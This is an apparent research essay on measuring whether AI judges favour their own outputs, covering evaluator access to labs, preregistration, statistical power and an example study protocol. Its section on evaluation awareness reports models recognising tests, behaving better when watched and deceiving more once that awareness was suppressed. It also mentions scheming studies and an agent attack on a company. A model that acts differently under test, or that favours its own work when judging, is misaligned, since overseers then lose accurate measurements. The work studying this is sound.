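Nobody outside the company that makes a closed model such as Claude or GPT has a trusted copy to check the service against. Researchers can compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones, which reveals a change but can't establish which model was running at the start. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that tests based on text alone work poorly when a provider uses a lightly compressed version of the model or substitutes another model for only some requests.

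A study of judges can detect changes more simply by having the judge repeat a fixed set of comparisons every day. Suppose its verdicts normally match those from the first day on 95% of 400 pairs. Chance would move that figure by about 1 percentage point, so a fall to 90% would be strong evidence of a change. The researchers could then analyse the data from before and after the change separately. This check would miss an update that affected only kinds of material outside the fixed set, and it wouldn't show whether the model, the system prompt or a filter had changed.

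### What nobody can repeat after a model is withdrawn

Companies announce when they will retire old models, and a study that takes a year to design, run and publish may appear after its judge has been retired. If the researchers kept every prompt, answer and verdict, others can still check the arithmetic, try another analysis or have new judges and human raters assess the same answers. But they cannot collect new verdicts from the retired judge. If the original team showed each pair in only one order, for instance, nobody can later measure how much position bias affected the result. The judge must also assess any substitute answers before it is retired, because its excess self-preference cannot be calculated without those verdicts.

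It is therefore worth collecting more verdicts than the planned analysis needs, including several repeats of each comparison. This is much less of a problem with open-weight models because researchers can keep a copy of the weights, although that doesn't preserve a product that someone else built around them. Anthropic promised in 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That makes a later replication possible in principle, but only if Anthropic lets somebody run the old model with the old system prompt and filters.

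### When a model notices the test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises an interaction as a test. Gupta and colleagues use a narrower definition for Bloom, counting only awareness that a model expresses without being asked. Of the 16 models they compared on four behaviours, only Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4 did this repeatedly.

They also checked whether self-preference was lower when the model seemed aware of being tested. In 150 two-turn conversations with Sonnet 4.5, an evaluator scored how unrealistic or invalid each scenario was and how aware the target seemed of being tested. Conversations with high scores on these scales tended to show less self-preference, and removing those that scored 7 or more slightly raised the measured rate. This is consistent with Sonnet 4.5 behaving better when it noticed a test. But a clumsy scenario could also both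 make the model suspicious and give it little reason to favour itself, in which case awareness would not have caused the lower self-preference.

Removing conversations in which the model suspects a test helps only when the model says it suspects one, and models can apparently recognise many more tests than they mention. According to the Opus 4.8 card, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8 could tell evaluations from real use with 79% accuracy when asked, up from 68% for Opus 4.7. Without being asked, it mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.3% of runs on one sabotage evaluation and 1.2% on another.

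Anthropic also suppressed the patterns inside Opus 4.8 that seemed to represent awareness of a test. The model then cooperated with misuse and deceived somewhat more, so part of its good behaviour may depend on that awareness. In one case, however, suppressing a meaningless pattern reduced the model's remarks about being tested by roughly as much, so the change may have come simply from disturbing the model. Outsiders can't run this experiment on a closed model. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) similarly warns that greater awareness of tests may have distorted its own results, which looked much better after training.

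If AI judges can tell when they are being tested, a study of self-preference could show an improvement where there is none. Suppose two judges favour their own answers by 10 points when they don't detect a test and by nothing when they do. If the older judge detects 20% of tests and the newer one 60%, their measured biases will be 8 and 4 points. The newer judge will look half as biased, although users would get a 10-point bias from both. A judge that detects a test might also mark its own answers down to appear fair, which could make it look biased against them.

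How much this happens probably depends on the design. A prompt that shows three poems and tells the judge that it wrote the second makes the conflict of interest obvious. An ordinary request to compare two unlabelled answers looks much the same in a test as in an automated grading system, so it gives the judge little sign that its fairness is being checked. The judge may recognise a question from a public benchmark, but it would most likely treat the task as a test of the models that wrote the answers. Blind evaluation with fresh questions should therefore be less affected by test awareness than Anthropic's and Bloom's labelled scenarios. Nobody seems to have measured the difference for self-preference.

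### Where realistic material can come from

Researchers can make a test more realistic by using public prompts from real users, replaying logged requests or running a hidden comparison in a live product.

Public prompts are the easiest to get. WildChat, released in 2024, contains a million conversations between ChatGPT and people who agreed to share them in return for free access. The physicians' questions in the Stanford medical study are another example. Anyone can put such prompts to today's models and have judges compare the answers. The requests are real, but the system prompt, the files and the consequences are missing, and people who share their chats for free access may not be typical users. Newer models may also have trained on the prompts. People's consent to share a chat doesn't cover the relatives, patients or colleagues they mention in it, and software that removes names misses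 some.

Replaying production transcripts keeps much more of the context. A company that grades answers with a model takes a request from its logs, with the original instructions and attachments, and sends it to the judge again. It can replace one answer with another model's and keep everything else the same. The replay doesn't affect the person who made the request, but that person probably never agreed to be in an experiment, and a contract with a business customer may forbid it. Replays also become less faithful over time if the judge uses tools, because the files and web pages it consulted the first time may have changed. Opus 4.8 rated transcripts drawn from real sessions as more realistic than simulated ones, but less realistic than genuine sessions.

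A hidden comparison in live traffic is the most realistic test. The operator sends a random share of grading requests to a second judge, whose verdicts take effect. The first judge's requests contain no sign of a test, because they are real. Chatbot Arena, the public site where people vote between two unnamed models, does something similar, but its visitors know they are comparing models. In a hidden comparison, some people get a decision from a judge that may be worse, and telling them beforehand might change how they behave. A test on job applicants or patients would need independent ethical review, and a replay in which the verdicts have no effect would usually be better.

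| Material | Realism gained | Main privacy or consent problem | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public prompts | Real requests, without the product around them | Personal details, often about third parties | Anyone |
| Replayed transcripts | Real instructions, files and system prompt | Users never agreed to the new use | The developer, or a business with its own logs |
| Hidden live comparison | The real system and real consequences | People don't know that chance affects their outcome | Whoever operates the product |

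### Who can see enough, and who can publish it

A developer is often best placed to test its own product because it has the logs, the system prompts and the old versions. But it also gains from a good result, since a finding that its model favours itself could drive customers away and cast doubt on its safety tests. Outsiders have less reason to be lenient, but they can see only what ordinary users see.

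Competitors can test each other's models, since neither gains from flattering the other, though a rival may have an interest in finding faults. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* notes that both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests, so the products themselves were not tested.

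In September 2026, both companies promised to go further and let outside evaluators work in-house with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, had begun to receive this access. Six METR researchers have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can demand redactions in a few predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

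However, Anthropic's staff are not allowed to share customer data with METR. On these terms, METR could presumably study how Claude grades other Claude models inside Anthropic. Even that would be valuable, since the company uses those grades in its safety tests. But METR probably couldn't study how Claude grades for a paying business.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

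- Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers.
- Goodfire analyses the inside of models during training.
- METR examines OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores, and the company's monitoring.
- Transluce reviews OpenAI's alignment evaluations for gaps.

None of these tasks is about biased judging or ChatGPT users' conversations. Transluce's comes closest, because a review of the evaluations could cover which models do the grading.

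The assessors can see some unreleased models, source code and training data, but on restrictive terms. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. A researcher quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

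According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's reports can include what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. He welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly what limited its work, so readers should at least learn what it couldn't check.

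METR also studied about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data for a November report and concluded that the company's public risk report had understated how fast its AI development was accelerating. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. An Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that the redactions make the work harder to check. A study of self-preference with the same access and redactions could correct a developer's account, but other researchers might be unable to repeat it.

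Logs also have to be complete, and somebody has to read them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that when METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, they received a fuller set of transcripts only on their third and last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They left much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. A study of self-preference that did the same would depend on model judges to find out whether model judges are fair, so people would need to read at least a sample of the transcripts.

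Financial ties can also compromise an evaluator's independence. Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its work as an evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter in which evaluators argue that they shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR accepts no payment, but the companies give it free use of their models.

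Researchers could also test deployed judges through the businesses that use them, because those businesses hold their own grading logs. A software company that has Claude review code by several models could rerun last month's reviews with a second judge. A university team would keep the record of which model wrote each piece of code and control publication. The company would need permission from its staff and customers but no special access from Anthropic. It still couldn't see the provider's hidden filters or unannounced updates, so it would have to repeat a fixed set of comparisons throughout the study.

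## Fixing the design in advance: hypotheses, sample size and analysis

Researchers with access to a deployed judge still have to choose which judges to count, which measure of bias to report and what to do with refusals. If they choose after seeing the data, those choices can determine the result. Two studies already described show how.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, whether models appear to favour their own unlabelled work depends on the analysis. With all ten judges included, the estimated self-preference was +0.181 points (95% interval 0.13 to 0.23), which suggests that they do. Chae and colleagues also ran the analysis without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. The estimate fell to +0.003 (−0.05 to 0.06), which suggests that they don't. A third analysis kept all ten judges but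 let the bias differ from judge to judge. The estimate was again +0.181, but the interval widened to −0.08 to 0.44, which suggests that ten judges are too few to tell.

Leaving out the two judges was reasonable. A judge that scores almost everything alike can't tell good selections from bad ones, and it will seem to favour its own selections if the other judges score them low. But only a rule dated before the results could show that the team would have dropped the same judges if doing so had raised the estimate. Awuni and colleagues had such a rule for their human annotators, a set of quality criteria under which they excluded one of the three.

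In the Stanford medical study, the result depends on the measure. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the outside judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower. All eight judges favoured themselves by rank, but only four favoured themselves by more than 0.02 points when scoring, and the average across all eight was +0.17 on a scale from 0 to 5. Ansari and colleagues prefer ranks because judges differ in how strictly they score, which is a good reason. However, their power analysis, which calculates how many questions they needed, covers the score measure and the win rate but not the rank measure they call primary. This doesn't prove that they chose the primary measure late, but a time-stamped plan would have settled the question.

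Whether researchers use a model through its public website or its API can matter as much. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, had GPT-4o assign model names to good and bad words. On the website, it favoured its own name over Claude's in 90% of answers and over Gemini's in 98%. Through the API, the figures were 51% and 53%, no different from chance. They rose to 91% and 94% when the system prompt identified the model as ChatGPT. Word association is a different task from judging output, but a team that tried both routes and published only one could have reported either a very large bias or none.

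### Preregistered studies so far

No published study of model judges seems to have preregistered self-preference as its main question, although registries such as OSF and AsPredicted may hold plans that haven't led to a paper. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) comes closest. Five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compared 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, each with a vote from the person who asked the question. The study's main aim was to test whether a conclusion about two systems is more trustworthy when a judge from another company reaches it too.

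Han and Kim froze the prompt, the hypotheses, the rules for ties and refusals, and the analysis code before requesting any of these verdicts. They had predicted that the judges' rankings of nine systems would match the human ranking with a median correlation above 0.8. The median was 0.67, so they reported that the prediction had failed. Without the threshold, they could easily have presented 0.67 as fairly good agreement.

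Han and Kim preregistered a secondary measure of each judge's preference for its own company, but this didn't ensure that the measure was the right one. It can't show self-preference, because none of the five judges had written any of the answers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored Anthropic's systems 0.101 higher than the voters did, on a scale where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Since it was harsher on other companies' systems, the planned measure shows a clear preference for its own company. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna overrated Anthropic's systems by 0.245. The judges from the other two companies overrated them by 0.068 on average, and compared with those judges, Opus 5.5 favoured its own company by only 0.03.

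They also departed from the plan after seeing the results for the three Anthropic judges. They dropped a planned sixth judge, which would have required another hosting account, and changed how they counted majority votes. The paper discloses both changes, so readers can allow for them.

A second preregistered project failed because it set its stability threshold too high. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) required a judge to pass stability tests before it was used for anything else. One test repeated 100 identical requests the next day, each for a ranking of ten candidates, and required the same ranking at least 99% of the time. The judge reached 78%. Later experiments found agreement of only about 80% within a single day, and between 74% and 88% across four providers. No judge of this kind could have passed, so the threshold could not distinguish more stable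 judges from less stable ones.

Zhu and Zhang recommend running a small pilot to measure the judge's noise before setting a threshold. Researchers should then simulate the planned test, and fix the threshold only if a sound judge would pass at least 90% of the time and a faulty one at most 10%. The pilot that showed their own threshold was unreachable cost three yuan, less than half a dollar. Much of the instability came from requiring the judge to rank ten candidates in the same order every time. Repeated requests agreed on individual pairs within those rankings about 98.6% of the time.

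### Does preregistration suit research on language models?

In *Preregistering NLP research* (2021), van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer drew up questions that a preregistration in natural language processing (NLP) should answer. They favour registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan and the journal decides on publication before anyone has results. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) adds that early review could save computing costs, since reviewers can catch a flaw before anyone runs the experiment. At least one journal, ACM Transactions on Recommender Systems, accepts preregistered plans, according to *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023). But Zhu and Zhang note that few NLP researchers have carried out a preregistered study.

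Preregistration allows unplanned discoveries, so it can be used even if much of this work is exploratory. Mahbub and Feng, for example, expected self-preference to fall when both answers were in the judge's style, but found that it rose. A preregistered paper can report a finding like this under its own heading, and the next study can test it. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) describes a procedure in which researchers follow the plan as closely as they can and report any departures.

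Fast model turnover is the more serious objection. Ansari and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 in a paper from September 2026, and by November Han and Kim were already using Opus 5.5. If reviewers take six months over a registered report, the models named in it may be out of date before the study begins. Researchers can avoid this by registering a rule for choosing the models instead of naming them. They can also register a plan without peer review, which takes a day, but they then lose the early criticism and the promise of publication.

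Model turnover makes it easier to show that a plan came first. Judging is so cheap that a time stamp proves less than it does in medicine. Han and Kim spent about $157 on it, so a dishonest team could run a whole study in private, keep the analysis it liked and then register that as its plan. The team couldn't do this if the judges hadn't been released or the questions hadn't been written, so a plan registered before either of those is much stronger evidence than a time stamp alone.

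### How many comparisons?

In Guey and Bougault's study of verified corrections, the 95% interval for the difference between author models and outside judges ran from −12.9 to +2.7 points. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error was about 4 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference, a study needs a standard error 2.8 times smaller than that difference (1.96 for the usual significance test, plus 0.84 for the 80%). Detecting a 5-point difference would therefore require a standard error of about 1.8 points. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the study would have needed about five times its 85 comparisons.

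| True difference, in points | Comparisons needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 10 | 106 |
| 5 | 422 |
| 2 | 2,640 |
| 1 | 10,600 |

These are numbers of usable cases, which can be much smaller than the number of questions. Roytburg and colleagues found only 20 usable cases in 500 maths problems for Qwen2.5 72B. At that rate, 422 cases would take more than 10,000 problems.

Repeating a question adds much less information than asking a new one. When Han and Kim had judges assess 500 pairs three times, the three verdicts were identical for 81% of pairs with GPT-6 Luna and for all of them with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The formula for panels of correlated judges also applies to repeats. If repeated verdicts have a correlation of 0.8, ten verdicts on one question are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent verdicts, so 1,000 verdicts, ten on each of 100 questions, are equivalent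 to about 122.

In their tests on business decisions, Lehr and colleagues collected 11,520 responses, but these covered variants of only three situations, in which GPT-4o assessed a job applicant, a security product or a hospital chatbot. With 240 responses per condition, they could measure very precisely how the model reacted to that applicant, but much less precisely how it would react to others.

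### Ten judges are a small sample

More questions can't help with the differences between judges. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true bias from one judge to another and σ the noise in a single judgment. With *J* judges and *n* independent judgments from each, the standard error of the average bias is

√(τ² / *J* + σ² / (*J* × *n*))

Only the second term shrinks as the number of judgments grows. The table shows the result for τ = 0.5 points and σ = 1.

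| Judges | Judgments per judge | Total judgments | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.161 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.158 |
| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 0.085 |

With ten judges, the standard error cannot fall below 0.5 / √10, or 0.158. The study could reliably detect an average bias of about 0.5 points, but detecting one of 0.2 would take around 50 judges. Models from the same family probably resemble one another, so they wouldn't all count as separate judges.

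The third analysis by Chae and colleagues fits this calculation closely. They estimated a τ of 0.41, which for ten judges implies a standard error of at least 0.130, and their interval corresponds to a standard error of 0.133. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty therefore came from having only ten judges, even though they collected 9,000 blind evaluations.

The Stanford study's published interval for the average bias, 1.18 to 1.26 places, describes how the same eight judges would do on similar questions. Treating the eight published estimates as a sample from a wider population of models widens the interval to about 0.5 to 2.0. Because models from the same company are alike, each of the four companies could instead count as one observation, which gives an interval of −0.2 to 2.7 that includes zero.

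Neither calculation casts doubt on the finding that these eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did. But the claim that language models in general favour their own medical answers covers models nobody tested, and models from four companies are weak evidence for it. The available models also change every few months, so there is no obvious population to sample from. It is usually better to name the judges and report a result for each. Anyone choosing a judge needs these individual results, because the average could be zero even if half the judges favour themselves and half do the opposite.

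### Showing that a bias is absent

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that there is no bias, because the study may have been too small to detect it. To claim that any bias is too small to matter, researchers need an equivalence test. They first set limits by stating the smallest bias that would matter in either direction, then check whether the data rule out a bias outside those limits. In the usual version, called two one-sided tests, the bias counts as negligible if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the limits.

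If the limits are ±5 points, Guey and Bougault's study fails the test, because its 90% interval runs from about −11.6 to +1.4. Taken at face value, the interval does rule out a bias of +5. That would be enough if the plan had said that only favouritism towards a model's own output mattered, but a researcher who decides this after seeing the interval is removing the limit that the data crossed.

Showing equivalence also takes more data. If the true difference is zero, a study as noisy as Guey and Bougault's would need about 460 comparisons for an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test with limits of ±5 points, and about 2,900 with limits of ±2. If the true difference is 2 points, it would need about 930 comparisons with limits of ±5.

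The estimate of +0.003 from Chae and colleagues would pass with limits of ±0.1 points, so we can reasonably conclude that those eight judges showed no important average bias on that task. With all ten judges, the interval reaches 0.44, so the conclusion can't be extended to models in general. Zhu and Zhang's comparison of same-day and next-day stability shows why the whole interval has to fit within the limits. The difference was 0.005, well inside their limits of ±0.03, but the interval ran from −0.03 to 0.04. A second round, over five days, brought the interval within the limits.

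The limits should be in units that matter to a user. When Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, it gave 5.17 out of 7 to a job applicant who praised GPT and 4.98 to one who praised Gemini. The gap is 0.76 standard deviations, which researchers would normally call fairly large, but it is that large only because GPT-4o gave almost the same scores every time. Whether a gap of this size matters to a user depends on how often two applicants have scores that close.

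### Many judges, many tests

Testing eight judges on three tasks takes 24 tests, and each could produce a false positive. If no judge has any bias and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one comes out significant at the 5% level is 71%. Holm's method corrects for this. Researchers sort the p-values and compare the smallest with 0.05/24, the next with 0.05/23 and so on, stopping at the first that is too large.

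The correction can change which findings are significant. When Ansari and colleagues showed the judges which model had written each answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro's bias fell by 0.24 places and Claude Opus 5's by 0.11. After the correction, only Opus 5's smaller drop was still significant, because its data were less noisy.

With 24 tests, a study needs nearly twice as many cases as with one test to keep the same power for the first comparison, so it helps to name a few primary tests and label the rest exploratory. Holm's method also corrects only for the tests that researchers count, so it doesn't correct for a team trying several ways of handling ties and reporting only one.

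### An example protocol

The plan below tests the claim that leading models, when reviewing code, choose their own faulty programs more often than equally faulty ones by other models. Roytburg and colleagues found an excess of 10.3 points for Qwen2.5 72B on code. For the new study to count as a replication, the researchers would have to state that they expect the claim to hold for leading models of any generation.

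| Part of the plan | Choice |
|---|---|
| Judges | From each of four companies, the most expensive model open to any customer on the day data collection starts |
| Access | The API, with dated versions and the system prompt of a real code-review product; 72 cases per judge again through the product itself |
| Tasks | Programming problems written after the plan's registration date, with hidden tests |
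| Other authors | Four models from companies that have no judge in the study |
| Anchor | The hidden tests |
| Usable case | The judge's program fails, a rival's passes, and a substitute fails the same tests as the judge's |
| Blinding | No names in any prompt; 240 cases per judge also in a uniform style, after a rerun of the tests; coded data for the analysts |
| Label conditions | 240 cases per judge again with the labels "your own program" and "another model's program", once true and once swapped |
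| Outside judges | The other three judges, on every pair |
| Primary outcome | Excess self-preference beyond what the outside judges show, one figure per judge |
| Ties and refusals | Half a vote for each program |
| Exclusions | Any judge that picks the correct program in fewer than 60% of 200 pairs by the other authors |
| Statistical model | Average over cases; intervals from resampling whole problems; Holm's method over four judges |
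| Smallest effect that matters | 5 percentage points |
| Sample | 720 usable cases per judge |

The outside judges address the main weakness of earlier substitution tests, that one wrong answer may be more convincing than another. Suppose a judge picks its own faulty program over the correct one in 34% of cases, but picks the substitute over the correct one in only 22%, a difference of 12 points. If the outside judges pick the same two programs in 27% and 21% of cases, 6 of those 12 points probably reflect how convincing the judge's program is. The primary outcome is the remaining 6 points. Some of that could still come from the judge misreading the problem both when writing its program and when judging it, so the plan should describe the outcome as the judge favouring its own errors, without naming a cause.

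Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and its score for the pair is the average of the two verdicts, so a judge that picks a different program each time scores one half. The researchers also report refusals separately for the judge's own programs and the substitutes, since a judge might refuse only when it recognises its own work.

The exclusion rule relies only on programs that none of the judges wrote, so it can't favour one result over another. A judge that guessed would get at least 60% of 200 pairs right less than 1% of the time. The researchers apply the rule before they look at any verdict on the judges' own work, and they publish the results for all four judges alongside the results after exclusions.

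The 5-point limit is based on how the verdicts are used. If a judge's own program is the worse one in 20% of comparisons, an excess of 5 points changes one choice in 100. A company that merges thousands of changes a month might want a stricter limit, which would require a larger sample.

The sample size assumes that the outcome has a standard deviation of 40 points across cases, slightly more than the 37 implied by Guey and Bougault's interval. At the strictest of Holm's thresholds for four judges, detecting 5 points with 80% power then takes about 714 cases. If the standard deviation were 50, it would take about 1,120. A pilot with 100 cases per judge, on older problems excluded from the main data, would check the assumed standard deviation.

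If one problem in five yields a usable case, the study needs 3,600 new problems, which is the most demanding part of the plan. The researchers can add problems in batches until every judge has 720 cases, as long as they check only the number of cases, not the verdicts. The main comparison takes about 46,000 verdicts, roughly as many as Han and Kim collected, but using the most expensive models would cost far more than the $157 they spent.

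The smaller parts can detect only larger effects. With 240 cases, the label test would reliably detect a shift of about 7 points. The 72 cases run in the product itself would reveal a difference of about 13 points from the API, enough to catch a gap like the one Lehr and colleagues found. The plan leaves out essays and advice, for which people would have to supply the anchor. Adding 150 such questions might give 50 usable cases per judge and a margin of error of 11 points, so any such addition should count as exploratory.

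The plan must also specify how to interpret each outcome. A judge shows self-preference if its excess is significantly above zero after Holm's correction. It shows no meaningful bias if its 90% interval lies entirely between −5 and +5 points. With a standard error of 1.5 points, no judge can meet both conditions. An estimate above 3.7 always counts as self-preference, and one within 2.5 points of zero counts as no meaningful bias. An estimate in between may count as self-preference if other judges' results are clearer, because Holm's later thresholds are easier to meet. Otherwise, the result for that judge is inconclusive.

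The replication succeeds if at least three of the four judges show self-preference. It fails if at least three show either no bias that matters or a significant bias against themselves. Any other combination gives a result for each judge but leaves the claim undecided. Assuming the judges' results are independent, the study would succeed about 91% of the time if all four had a true excess of 5 points, and fail about 96% of the time if none had any. A true excess of around 3 points would often leave the claim undecided, and only a larger sample could prevent that.
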